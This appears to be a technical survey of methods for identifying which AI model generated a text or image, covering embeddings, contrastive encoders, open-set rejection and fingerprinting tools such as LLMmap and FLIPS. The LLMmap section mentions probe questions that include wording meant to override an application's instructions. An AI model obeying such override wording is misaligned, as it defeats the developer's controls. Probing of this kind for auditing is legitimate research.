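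A modern embedding scored 14 points lower than word counts, probably because it was built for search. A search engine should treat "Certainly! Below is a simple guide to cooking salmon" and "Here's how to cook salmon" as nearly the same text, so an encoder built for search discards much of the difference between a model that writes "certainly" and one that writes "here". The resulting vector mostly represents the subject, which all eight answers to a prompt share, while word counts record "certainly" and "here" separately. Consistent with this explanation, the embedding overtook word counts when Modarres and colleagues subtracted from each vector what the eight answers to a prompt had in common. An auditor with a single text cannot do this.

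Modarres and colleagues removed up to 15 words from each end of every text, then the formatting, punctuation and capital letters. Most of the meaning survives these changes, but the embedding's accuracy fell from 66.04% to 50.94%. The accuracy of the word and character frequencies fell less, to 67.76%. Text-embedding-3-small evidently registers some surface features as well as meaning, though less completely than a direct count does.

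Embeddings can identify the source model more accurately than word counts if the encoder is trained. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, word counts reached 85.5% accuracy and the trained encoder reached 95.1% on the same replies, with punctuation and formatting removed. Only ready-made embeddings did worse than word counts, as in the test by Rezaei and colleagues. Word counts are a sensible baseline for any learned fingerprint, but published work does not always include that comparison.

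### How much text a match needs

Sun and colleagues also cut off each reply after a fixed number of tokens. Given only the first token, the classifier was correct about half the time on the five chat models, because the models prefer different opening words. Accuracy rose with length and began to level off at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

The result for one token depends on having the start of the reply. An auditor may have only a paragraph from the middle of a document, and people often delete a chatbot's opening line before they use the rest. Losing the opening need not reduce accuracy much. When Modarres and colleagues cut up to 15 words from each end of their texts and changed nothing else, accuracy using word and character frequencies fell from 80.07% to 76.27%.

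In a test more useful to the auditor, Sun and colleagues asked the four open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. The classifier identified the source of 93.0% of these paragraphs, compared with 96.3% of replies of normal length. A short text can therefore be enough to identify the model if the text is a complete reply and the candidates are few and unrelated.

Length matters much more under harder conditions. Modarres and colleagues had another model reword replies, stripped out the formatting and punctuation, and then took excerpts. With eight candidate models, accuracy was about 22% on 50 words from the beginning or the middle, about 27% on the last 50 words, and about 50% on the full reply. Accuracy was higher on unaltered text but grew with length in the same way.

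Longer texts are also easier to match in work on authorship in general. *AuthBench* (2026) tests how well vectors from many encoders match texts by the same author. With vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, a search returned a text by the right author among its first five results 13.5% of the time for short documents and 54.3% for the longest. For verification, the best equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 10.4% for short documents and 4.8% for the longest. These figures do not concern AI generators, but they suggest that an auditor checking a claim about one paragraph should expect roughly twice the error rate of one who has a long document.

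### New prompts and new genres

The prompt behind a disputed text seldom comes from the auditor's own collection. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the four open models and four collections of prompts, two of which (LmsysChat and WildChat) contain real users' conversations with chatbots. They trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on all four. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.8%. For any test collection, training on a different one lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 percentage points. Replies to LmsysChat prompts were the hardest to attribute, even for the classifier trained on them, which got 91.8% right.

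Modarres and colleagues found a larger effect. Their 799 prompts came from four sources, and they trained on three sources at a time and tested on the fourth, using all the features together. Mean accuracy was 75.52%, about six points lower than when every source contributed to training. Accuracy was 84.19% and 81.41% on two of the sources, but these were separate samples from one larger collection, so the classifier had trained on prompts much like those in the test. On the other two, which had no closely matching source in the training data, accuracy was 68.63% and 67.88%. About 68% is therefore the better estimate for a new kind of prompt. One of these two sources included tasks such as rewriting a given passage, which leave little room for a model's habits to show.

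A change of genre can reduce performance far more. In their multilingual study, La Cava and colleagues trained detectors on news articles and tested them on social-media posts, with the same number of categories. The contrastively trained encoder, the only metric-learning method compared, fell from an average F1 of 0.90 to 0.24. It still did better than every other method, including the classifier built on Qwen3-4B, which fell from 0.93 to 0.19. Random guessing scores about 0.125. Social-media posts are also shorter than news articles, so the drop could reflect length as well as genre.

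The drop resembles the one on OpenTuringBench, where a detector trained only on news lost about half its score on essays. Classifiers trained on varied chat prompts lost little when the prompts changed, perhaps because phrases such as "certainly" and "based on" occur in chat replies on any subject. Those phrases are less likely to appear in a news article or a post written in somebody else's voice. The texts stored at enrolment should therefore belong to the same genre as the text in dispute, since a provider's chat replies, for example, are weak reference material for a fake news article.

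### From one language to another

Models also leave fingerprints in languages other than English. Modarres and colleagues had their prompts translated into Persian and Mandarin Chinese and repeated the eight-way test within each language. Word and character frequencies identified the model 86.98% of the time in Persian and 83.79% in Chinese, slightly more often than in English.

Recognizing a model in one language from a fingerprint learned in another is much harder. Modarres and colleagues left out word and character frequencies, which are useless here because a Persian text shares hardly any words or letters with an English one. The general-purpose embedding can at least represent all three languages in one space. It gave the following accuracies, where guessing would again give 12.5%.

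| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Persian | Tested on Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.04% | 32.63% | 40.23% |
| Persian | 16.81% | 69.60% | 24.40% |
| Chinese | 30.03% | 39.36% | 68.48% |

Averaged over the six changes of language, the embedding was right 30.58% of the time. Layout and length features were right 29.65% of the time, so habits such as using lists and headings carry over between languages about as well as anything this embedding captures.

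La Cava and colleagues measured the same effect with trained encoders on news articles in 18 languages. Of the methods trained only on English, the contrastive one did best, with an F1 of 0.43 across all the languages. Training it only on Russian gave 0.64, and training it on all 18 languages gave 0.90, though with about 18 times as many texts. The researchers attribute Russian's advantage to its many word endings, which might push an encoder to learn deeper patterns than English does.

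Results from Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, cast doubt on that explanation. They had five recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and two versions of Gemini, write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. With 10 to 30 training books per model, Russian was the worst of the six languages to train on. A classifier based on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa averaged an F1 of 0.410 on the other five languages after training on Russian, compared with 0.894 after training on Italian. The two studies differ in genre, text length and models, and any of these could matter more than word endings.

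Within one language, no method was always best. Simple frequency counts often did best when they had enough training books, and the best scores came close to 1. In most tests across languages, the same counts scored close to zero. Scores could fall below random guessing because every method could decline to answer, which Greco and colleagues counted as a miss. XLM-RoBERTa transferred best overall, followed by DeTeCtive, the contrastive method with the family tree in its loss. Trained encoders therefore have an advantage over counting across languages, but it is uneven. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.981 on Spanish books after training on Italian, but averaged 0.582 on Chinese books across the other five training languages.

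The Italian classifier scored 0.956 on Italian books in familiar genres and 0.676 on Italian books in new genres. It did worse on new genres in Italian than on familiar genres in Spanish, even with whole books to classify.

### One short text of unknown origin

If the auditor knows that a paragraph is a complete, unedited chat reply of about 100 words, and that one of four or five unrelated models wrote it, the results above make the wording alone strong evidence of which one did. Usually the auditor knows less than that, and the most dangerous gap is not knowing which models could have written the text.

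Even a system designed to avoid false accusations can misattribute text from a model family it wasn't trained to recognise. *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025), a paper from Copyleaks, which sells AI-text detection, describes a system that uses three different classifiers trained on four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models). The system names a family only when all three classifiers agree. On 200,000 test texts from these families, it declined to answer for about 1%, and its average false acceptance rate on the rest was 0.04%. But it attributed 74.2% of texts by DeepSeek-R1, which belongs to none of the four families, to OpenAI.

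If an auditor collected 100 texts, half by OpenAI models and half by DeepSeek-R1, the system would attribute about 49 of the first half and 37 of the second half to OpenAI. About 43% of its attributions to OpenAI would be wrong, even though its measured false acceptance rate was 0.04%, because that rate applies only to texts from the families in the test. This doesn't happen with every model outside those families, since the system assigned none of Grok-1's texts to a family. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of training, the classifier similarly attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's replies to ChatGPT.

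Fingerprints had not faded by late 2026, even as models improved. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used no embedding and no enrolled texts. They showed a leading language model a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but was right at most 35% of the time for the other eight companies.

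Texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, usually passed for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models usually passed for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. The 98% is the share of the three companies' texts that Opus 5.5 recognised, but an auditor who gets the answer "Anthropic" needs to know what share of the texts given that answer really came from Anthropic. That share depends on how many texts by Kimi K3 and similar models are in circulation, which an accuracy test cannot measure.

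McGovern and colleagues, whose own classifier had average scores above 0.9, urge caution for a related reason. They argue that average accuracy over a large test set is the wrong basis for judging one person's text because of the harm a single error can do. They advise teachers not to trust any classifier's prediction until researchers know more about how certain a prediction about an individual text can be.

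## Does the same approach work for images?

Identifying the generator works at least as well for unaltered images as for text, but the best published accuracy comes from an ordinary classifier, not from metric learning. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) trained a small network on 750 images from each of 25 generators, all given the same captions. The network identified the right generator for 98.9% of the test images, compared with 4% for random guessing. On a less controlled collection from 27 generators, including Midjourney 7 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, it was right 95.0% of the time. In both collections, about 85% of its errors were between closely related generators.

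Encoders trained by metric learning so far cope only in part with generators that appear after training.

### Where the trace comes from

The idea of fingerprinting image generators comes from camera forensics. A camera sensor's pixels respond slightly unequally to light, which leaves the same faint noise pattern in every photo. Investigators average the noise in many photos from one camera to estimate its pattern, then check whether a disputed photo contains it. *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints* (Song and AbdAlmageed, 2022) describes how researchers applied this method to AI. In 2019, Marra and colleagues tried it on generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators, and found that each left its own pattern. The same year, Yu and colleagues replaced the averaging with a trained network.

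A generator has no sensor, so its pattern comes from computation. Many generators first produce a small grid of numbers, which a decoder enlarges to full size in steps. This enlargement, or upsampling, fills in new pixels from their neighbours using the same rules for every picture, which leaves a faint repeating texture. Developers often reuse decoders, so different generators can leave the same texture. When Livne and colleagues grouped 27 generators by their average vectors, HiDream was grouped with the Flux models, whose decoder it shares.

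The texture is easiest to find in an image's frequencies. Low frequencies carry large shapes, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. When Livne and colleagues removed the lower half of the frequency range, and with it most of the visible content, their classifier identified the correct generator for 46.1% of images. When they removed the upper half instead, accuracy was 13.8%. They also added the high frequencies of one generator's images to real photos, plain grey squares and other generators' images. The stronger they made the added texture, the more often the classifier attributed the results to that generator.

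General-purpose embeddings discard much of this texture, just as they discard much of a text's wording. With 75 training images per generator, Livne and colleagues identified the generator with 91.3% accuracy from raw pixels but 55.6% from the embeddings of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions.

CLIP can still score well if the generators' images show different subjects. *One for All* (Fei, Dai and colleagues) tested it on versions of the GANs StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 that produce either animals or human faces. CLIP separated StyleGAN2's animals from its faces perfectly, but its AUROC for telling StyleGAN2's animals from StyleGAN3's was 50%, no better than chance.

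This complicates a result in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (Thieu, Zhang and Bai, 2026), which used CLIP and a simple classifier to verify whether OpenAI's DALL·E 3 had made an image. The AUROC was at least 98.5% against the three other generators in the training data. Against generators that were not in the training data, it was 92.5% for Midjourney, 92.6% for Adobe's Firefly and 86.2% for Stable Diffusion XL. But the DALL·E 3 images came from a separate collection, so part of the success may reflect what the pictures show rather than which model made them. Fine-tuning on unlabelled images from many sources, including Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL, raised the scores against those three to between 90% and 94%.

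It is also unclear how much of the trace comes from the model's weights. Livne and colleagues note that they cannot separate the weights' effect from that of settings such as the number of generation steps. Reference images made with default settings may therefore represent a generator poorly if the disputed image was made with unusual ones.

### Training on known generators

The most direct use of metric learning is to collect images from several generators and apply the supervised contrastive loss. Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, did this in four steps:

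1. They shrank every image to 256 × 256 pixels.
2. An encoder that had already learned to recognise objects in photos turned each image into 1,000 numbers.
3. They trained the encoder in batches of 6,000 images, so that each anchor had thousands of others to compare with.
4. They froze the encoder and stored the vectors of 150 images per generator. A new image gets its label by a vote among the 11 nearest stored vectors.

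The image experiments used GenImage, a collection of real photos and images from eight generators, none newer than 2023. The best encoder for this task was trained on real photos and three of the generators. Its F1 was 0.973 on those four categories and 0.523 on the other five generators, even though the system had 150 stored images from each. It recognised GLIDE well (0.950) but scored below 0.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. The vectors of these three overlapped even when the encoder was trained on all eight generators. Storing 5,000 images per generator instead of 150 raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points.

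They also tested open-set identification, which is easier because the system only has to reject new generators, not name them. A common measure for this is the open-set classification rate (OSCR). It combines two shares, which both depend on a confidence threshold τ:

- C(τ) is the share of images from known generators that the system attributes correctly with confidence above τ.
- F(τ) is the share of images from unknown generators that it attributes to any known generator with confidence of at least τ.

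The OSCR is the area under the curve of C against F as τ varies. Unlike the AUROC for telling known generators from unknown ones, it does not count a known generator's image as correct if the image is accepted but attributed to the wrong generator. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues divided the generators into known and unknown in four ways.

| Split | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
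| 1 | 89.82% | 95.16% | 79.36% |
| 2 | 99.67% | 96.48% | 86.46% |
| 3 | 99.91% | 96.30% | 87.00% |
| 4 | 99.93% | 96.40% | 87.43% |
| Mean | 97.33% | 96.09% | 85.05% |

The AUROC and OSCR figures in the last two columns are inconsistent. If both measures use the same confidence scores, the OSCR can fall below the AUROC by at most the share of known images that get the wrong label. In split 4 that share is 0.07%, so the OSCR should be at least 96.3%. The mismatch may arise because a vote among 11 neighbours produces only a few distinct scores and the two measures treat ties differently, or the AUROC may measure something else. The OSCR is the safer figure to compare with other work. Its gain over the best earlier method is about 4 points, compared with 15 for the AUROC.

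An average can also hide generators whose images the system almost never rejects. Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 of the 27 generators and held out the other ten. They repeated this with five different selections, and the mean OSCR was 87.5%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from known generators, the classifier rejected 99% of images from Google's Imagen 4 but only 3% from DALL·E 3. It also rejected only 3% of images from Midjourney 6 when that model was held out and Midjourney 7 was among the known generators.

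### Searching a registry

*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIDA, a system for cases where an auditor has only a few images from a new generator. LIDA keeps a registry with a few images from each generator, ranks them by similarity to the disputed image, and names the generator that produced the top match.

Before encoding an image, LIDA removes most of its visible content. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, stored as eight binary digits. LIDA uses only the last three digits, which give the remainder when the value is divided by 8. If the remainder is 0, LIDA sets the colour value to 0, and otherwise to 255. For example, 200 becomes 0 and 201 becomes 255. The result looks like noise, but traces of the generator stand out more clearly in it than in the original.

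The encoder first learns to sort real photos by subject from these noise images alone, and in doing so learns their general structure. It then adapts to the registry with two losses. One pulls images from the same generator towards a common centre, and the other separates real images from generated ones. Adding a generator therefore takes few images, but LIDA still uses a short round of training.

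Wang and colleagues report two measures. Rank-1 is the share of searches whose top result is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) also gives credit for correct images further down the ranking. With one registered image per generator, the score for a search is 1 divided by the position of the correct image, so a correct image in second place scores 50%.

| Registered images per generator | GenImage Rank-1 | GenImage mAP | WildFake Rank-1 | WildFake mAP |
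|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 61.5% | 50.6% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 56.3% | 55.4% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 54.0% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 57.1% |

GenImage has nine categories here and WildFake, a larger collection, has eleven, so guessing would give a Rank-1 of 11.1% on GenImage and 9.1% on WildFake. The mAP looks better than it is because putting nine images in random order would give about 31%. With one image per generator on GenImage, LIDA reached an mAP of 53.3% using only the first of its two adaptation losses, and adding the second raised it to the 61.5% in the table. The mAP falls as the registry grows because the system then has to rank several correct images highly, not just one.

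LIDA is much better at recognising broad types of generator than individual models. With ten registered images, it identified 98.5% of images from BigGAN, the only GAN among GenImage's generators, but only 13.1% of those from Wukong. When Wang and colleagues reduced the choice to real photos, GANs, Midjourney and other diffusion models (which build an image by removing noise in steps), Rank-1 accuracy rose to 88.7%.

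LIDA also did badly with more candidates. When Livne and colleagues gave it their full training set as a registry, it was right 24.0% of the time among their 25 generators and 17.7% among the 27. They then froze their own network and fitted only a new final layer to ten images from each GenImage category, which reached about 72%, compared with LIDA's 54%. But their network had already trained on 25 or 27 labelled generators, while LIDA's encoder had trained only on real photos before it adapted to the registry. An ordinary classifier trained on varied enough data can evidently produce useful embeddings for new generators, even if it wasn't trained to.

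### Learning from artificial fingerprints

More variety should help metric learning too. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected images from 45 generators with distinct designs. They trained a contrastive encoder on two-thirds of the generators and tested it on the rest. It beat earlier methods by about 2 percentage points at identifying which of five new generators had produced an image.

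Fei and colleagues went further and trained an encoder without any images from real generators. They created the variety themselves:

1. A network compresses a real photo and a decoder rebuilds it. The program picks the decoder's design at random each time, including how it enlarges the image and the order of its operations. There are about 1.65 trillion possible designs, and each leaves a slightly different texture.
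2. A second network isolates the noise in the rebuilt photo, and the program computes the strength of each frequency in that noise.
3. The encoder turns these frequencies into an embedding. The supervised contrastive loss treats photos rebuilt by the same decoder design as positives and photos rebuilt by other designs as negatives.
4. A small additional network learns to judge from two embeddings whether the same generator made both images.

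In part of the training, several decoders rebuild the same photos. The results have the same content and differ only in texture, so the encoder cannot use the subject to tell the decoders apart. Taking negatives from the same prompt serves the same purpose for text, but less strictly, because two models' answers to one prompt still differ in content.

Fei and colleagues tested whether an encoder could verify that a disputed image came from a target generator. They stored 100 images from the target, compared each disputed image with all of them and averaged the scores. The encoder had not been trained on any of the generators tested. The mean AUROC was 94.05% on one collection of ten generators and 83.05% on another of nine, compared with 77.6% and 68.6% for CLIP. (The paper prints 68.69% as CLIP's average on the first collection, but that figure belongs to a different encoder.) When they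 added a classifier trained on known generators, the OSCR on GenImage was 85.08%, almost the same as that of Álvarez Urueña and colleagues.

These averages cover pairs that vary widely in difficulty. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mean AUROC was 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 26 points across the other generators. A claim that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made an image may therefore be easy or almost impossible to check, depending on which generator is the alternative. In the StyleGAN test, the lowest score was 71.7%, for two StyleGAN2 models that differed only in their training images. This would be expected if the encoder had learned to tell decoder designs apart.

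### Many images, or many pieces of one

A single image's embedding reflects both its generator and the particular picture. Averaging the embeddings of several images keeps what they share and cancels much of the rest. If the deviations are independent and have standard deviation σ, the deviation of an average over n images is

σ / √n

so 100 images reduce it to a tenth.

Song and AbdAlmageed trained an encoder on sets of images. It computes features for each image and combines them into one vector for the whole set, and a contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of sets from the same generator. Compared with the same method on single images, this raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.1% on an older collection of GANs and from 72.2% to 73.8% on their own collection of more than 20 generators. The larger benefit was consistency, as the spread in accuracy across ten test runs fell by more than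 40% on both collections. The generators' fingerprints stopped becoming much more distinct at about 100 images per set, but the results kept getting more consistent up to 300.

Averaging embeddings across images helps an auditor who has many images from one account and good reason to think that one generator made them all. If the account used two generators, the average may match neither.

An auditor who has only one image can split it into pieces. The classifier by Livne and colleagues cuts an image into 64 × 64 pixel squares, scores each square separately and averages the scores. On the 25 generators, accuracy was 91.9% with one square, 98.2% with 16 and 98.9% with all of them, up to 256. Each additional square helps less because squares from the same picture are not independent.

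### Compression, blur and resizing

One such square is 0.4% of a 1024 × 1024 image but holds 12,288 colour values, whereas a paragraph of 100 words has about 130 tokens. The large number of values helps explain why a small piece of an image can identify its generator. But the values that identify the generator are often the ones that ordinary processing changes. JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail less exactly, blurring removes fine detail, and shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels.

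Training can compensate for some of this. Livne and colleagues trained a second version of their classifier on clean images and compressed, blurred and resized copies. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.0%, slightly below the original's 98.9%. Accuracy declined gradually as the damage increased, and heavy blur was the hardest to handle. The second version relied on coarser texture. With the upper half of the frequencies removed, it still classified 83.3% of images correctly, compared with 13.8% for the original. However, Livne and colleagues applied only one kind of damage to each image, while a website may both shrink and compress an upload. They also did not test deliberate attempts to evade the classifier.

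There is less evidence for the metric-learning systems. LIDA's input looks especially fragile, since changing a colour value by 1 can turn a 0 in the input into 255. Wang and colleagues still report that LIDA withstood JPEG compression well, but they tried no quality setting below 85%. Livne and colleagues trained on settings down to 60%. Blur distorted LIDA's input more directly than compression did. Fei and colleagues report no test of blur or compression.

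Some systems resize images themselves before analyzing them. Álvarez Urueña and colleagues shrink images before passing them to their encoder, so the encoder must use traces that survive shrinking. They also note that the generators produced images of different sizes. Shrinking images by different amounts can leave other traces, which an encoder might learn instead. Wu and colleagues avoid relying on shrunken images alone by giving their encoder both a resized copy, for the overall picture, and a full-resolution crop, for fine detail.

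Uploading an image can remove much of its fingerprint even when the image looks unchanged, whereas copying text preserves the words and most of the fingerprint with them. If the disputed image is a compressed copy from a website, the auditor should process the reference images the same way before enrolling them, and should measure the error rates on images processed that way.

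## Can it recognise a model added later, or say that none fits?

The main practical argument for metric learning is that an auditor can enrol a new model without retraining the encoder. Pasquini and colleagues tested how well this works with LLMmap, their tool for identifying the model behind an application by asking it eight questions.

### How LLMmap turns answers into a vector

Pasquini and colleagues chose the eight questions from a pool of about 50, each time adding the one that raised accuracy most. Some questions are about the model itself, such as its training data. Others involve a request that chat models normally refuse, a controversial subject or a mix of languages. A few include wording meant to override the application's instructions. A good question gets answers that differ between models but stay similar when the same model is used in different applications.

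LLMmap then processes the answers in four steps:

1. A ready-made text encoder turns each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers.
2. A trained layer reduces each question-and-answer pair to 384 numbers.
3. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the eight pairs into a single vector. It ignores their order.
4. A contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of two sets of answers if one model gave both, and pushes them apart if not.

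The ready-made encoder stays frozen, so LLMmap is metric learning on top of a general-purpose embedding. Training adjusts only about 8 million weights.

The positive pairs come from one model in different simulated applications. Each application has its own sampling settings and system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Some also supply retrieved documents or tell the model to reason step by step. The two members of a pair usually differ in all these ways, so the encoder learns to ignore such differences, just as same-prompt negatives teach a text encoder to ignore topic. Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications per model for training. The test applications used different system prompts, templates and sampling settings, except that both sets included a temperature of zero.

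### From 95% to 81%

The test covered 42 model versions: three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and 36 with downloadable weights. None is newer than 2024. Random guessing would be right 2.4% of the time.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on all 42 models | 95.35% |
| Embedding trained on all 42 models | 91.07% |
| Embedding, with the model enrolled after training | 81.26% |

For the last row, Pasquini and colleagues left out each of the 42 models in turn, trained the encoder on the other 41, stored a vector for the omitted model and checked how often LLMmap recognised it. Replacing the classifier with an embedding lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and adding the model after training lowered it by another ten. Together, these changes raised the error rate from about 5% to 19%. Accuracy was fairly even across the models added later, ranging from 72% to 88%.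 The accuracy of Álvarez Urueña and colleagues' image encoder varied much more between new generators.

One weakness of this test is that the eight questions were chosen using all 42 models, including the one left out of training. Pasquini and colleagues therefore enrolled ten more models that they had used neither to choose the questions nor to train the encoder, and accuracy was almost the same, at 81.69%. Accuracy was no higher for the five models with relatives among the original 42, such as earlier Llama or Qwen versions, than for the five without (81.38% against 82.00%). The relatives may have helped the encoder, but they were also candidates in the database, and most errors on the five models with relatives were confusions with those relatives.

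All these figures are for an easier task than attributing a found text. LLMmap uses eight answers to questions chosen to bring out differences, and its stored vectors come from the same questions, whereas a found text is a single answer to an unknown prompt. LLMmap's classifier reached about 90% accuracy with its three best questions, but needed many more when the questions were everyday instructions, such as summarising a paragraph. Pasquini and colleagues did not test everyday instructions on models enrolled later.

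### Adding a generator of found texts

In *When New Generators Arrive*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new source could be added after training. They used existing academic writing and social media posts by humans and five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. They trained an encoder on five of these six sources, froze it and then added the sixth.

Before the addition, the average F1 was about 0.93. Some loss was likely with any method, because six categories are harder to tell apart than five. On all six, the researchers' own method, RidgeFT, scored 0.886, while SimpleCIL, an existing method that represents each category by its stored average, scored about 0.79. RidgeFT's F1 on the new generator alone was 0.804.

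An average records where a generator's texts lie but not how they scatter, and much of the scatter comes from topic and length. RidgeFT first shrinks the directions in which texts by the same generator vary most. It then expands each vector to 4,096 features and stores, for each generator, the sum of its texts' features and the sum of the products of every pair of features. From these sums it computes a classifier in one step:

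W = (A + λI)⁻¹ B

B holds the feature sums, with one column per generator, and A adds up the products for all generators. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights in W from growing too large. Multiplying a new text's features by W gives a score for each generator, and the text is attributed to the one with the highest score. To add a generator, the auditor computes its sums and solves the equation again, without needing the older texts. The stored sums take at least 46 megabytes for six categories, while six centroids of 768 numbers would fit in about 20 kilobytes.

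RidgeFT is a classifier on a frozen encoder and does not use metric learning, but its results suggest that enrolling a model by its centroid alone can work poorly, and that an auditor can do better without retraining the encoder.

Performance falls as more categories are added. When the researchers started from three categories of academic text and added three more one at a time, the F1 on the categories already enrolled was 0.913 after the first addition and 0.861 after the third. They suggest retraining the encoder from time to time, because they expect a frozen one to miss the features that distinguish later generators.

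### Why the nearest centroid always gives an answer

In all these tests, the true model was enrolled, and the task was to find the best match among the enrolled models. Suppose an auditor has enrolled models A, B and C, but not D, an unrelated model, or A2, a close relative of A. The auditor measures the cosine distance from each of four outputs to each enrolled model's centroid.

| True source | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest | Gap to next |
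|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.75 | A | 0.52 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.34 | C | 0.32 |
| D (not enrolled) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 | B | 0.03 |
| A2 (not enrolled) | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.74 | A | 0.42 |

The nearest-centroid rule picks the model with the smallest of the three distances, so it always picks one, even in the two rows where the true source is missing.

No single distance limit handles all four outputs correctly. With a limit of 0.40, the system rejects D's output but attributes A2's to A. Rejecting A2's output requires a limit below 0.18, which also excludes the genuine output by C, whose texts scatter more widely. A separate limit for each model would handle all four correctly, but setting one for a required error rate takes many reference outputs.

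Pasquini and colleagues found that in LLMmap, the typical distance to the nearest stored vector varied too much between models for a single limit to be reliable. Instead, they trained a separate test for "unknown" using a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses six statistics of the distances to all stored vectors, such as their mean, minimum and variance. They tried it on the ten additional models, with each model's vector in the database for half of the cases and missing for the other half. The test was right 82.30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

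In practice, far fewer than half of cases may involve unknown models, which makes a warning less reliable. Suppose the test is wrong equally often on enrolled and unknown models, and 100 of 1,000 applications run on an unknown one. The test would flag about 82 of those 100 and about 159 of the 900 that run on enrolled models, so only about one warning in three would be correct.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) rejects a match when the best candidate is not clearly ahead of the next one. It also probes a live service, but compares answers using a general-purpose embedding and a count of shared word sequences. Requiring a larger gap led to more correct rejections when the true model was removed from the candidates, but also to the loss of more correct matches when it was present. In the example above, a minimum gap of 0.30 handles D's output correctly but still attributes A2's to A.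 If A2 were enrolled, outputs of either model would lie close to both centroids, so the gap would be small even when the match was right.

Radvand and Duenyas (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test whether a found text came from a known model or an unknown source, with a controlled rate of false positives. They treat the text as a random sequence of tokens and do not use embeddings. They prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the unknown source is distinguishable from the known model. That condition may not hold for a relative like A2.

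### Unknown models and unknown settings

Whether a source counts as unknown depends on what the auditor enrolled. LLMmap treats a model as the same whatever its system prompt. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, consider a regulator who has audited a model and wants to know whether a provider still runs it the same way. They try to recognise an *instance*, meaning a model's exact weights together with its system prompt, sampling settings and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory). One model at temperatures 0.6 and 0.8 counts as two instances. Their test set has 237 instances of 25 language models.

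FLIPS uses no learned embedding. It repeatedly asks the model for a random sequence of two symbols, which language models are bad at producing, and computes 57 statistics of each sequence. An ordinary classifier then matches these statistics to an instance. With 32 answers and every instance enrolled, it was right 76.6% of the time. LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33.4%. (An earlier version of the paper reported much higher accuracy for FLIPS, which turned out to come from a data leak.)

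To test rejection, Richardeau and colleagues left 23 instances out of the database at a time. The AUROC for separating unseen instances from enrolled ones was 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold they chose, recall was 41.1% and precision 22.9%, with 9.6% of the test cases unseen. In 1,000 cases, that means:

- 96 come from unseen instances. FLIPS flags about 39 of them and gives the other 57 the name of an enrolled instance.
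- 904 come from enrolled instances. FLIPS wrongly flags about 133 of them.

Flagging cases at random would give a precision of 9.6%, so FLIPS does better than chance, but more than three in four of its warnings are false.

Most of the difficulty in rejecting unseen instances comes from close relatives in the database. For 90.9% of the unseen cases, the best match in the database differed from the true instance in only one respect, such as the system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues removed these near matches, the AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.851 on comparable tests. Livne and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images, where fine-tuned versions of an enrolled model family were the hardest to reject.

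FLIPS's result therefore doesn't contradict LLMmap's 82.30%, because most of the unseen instances were enrolled models with unfamiliar settings. When every instance was enrolled, FLIPS almost always identified the underlying model correctly. Matching an unseen instance to another instance of the same model is usually correct for an auditor who only wants the model's name, but it is a false acceptance for a regulator, so a method that serves one well tends to serve the other badly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that LLMmap was deliberately designed to use questions whose answers would not be affected by small changes to a model.

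### How stored references go out of date

Developers often request a model by an alias such as gpt-4o, which the provider can redirect to a newer version at any time. A stored reference vector labelled only "gpt-4o" may then describe a model that the alias no longer points to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends using and recording a fixed version name instead, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. After either change, an old audit result no longer describes what the provider serves, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date. A stored centroid also goes out of date after these changes, with nothing in it to show this.

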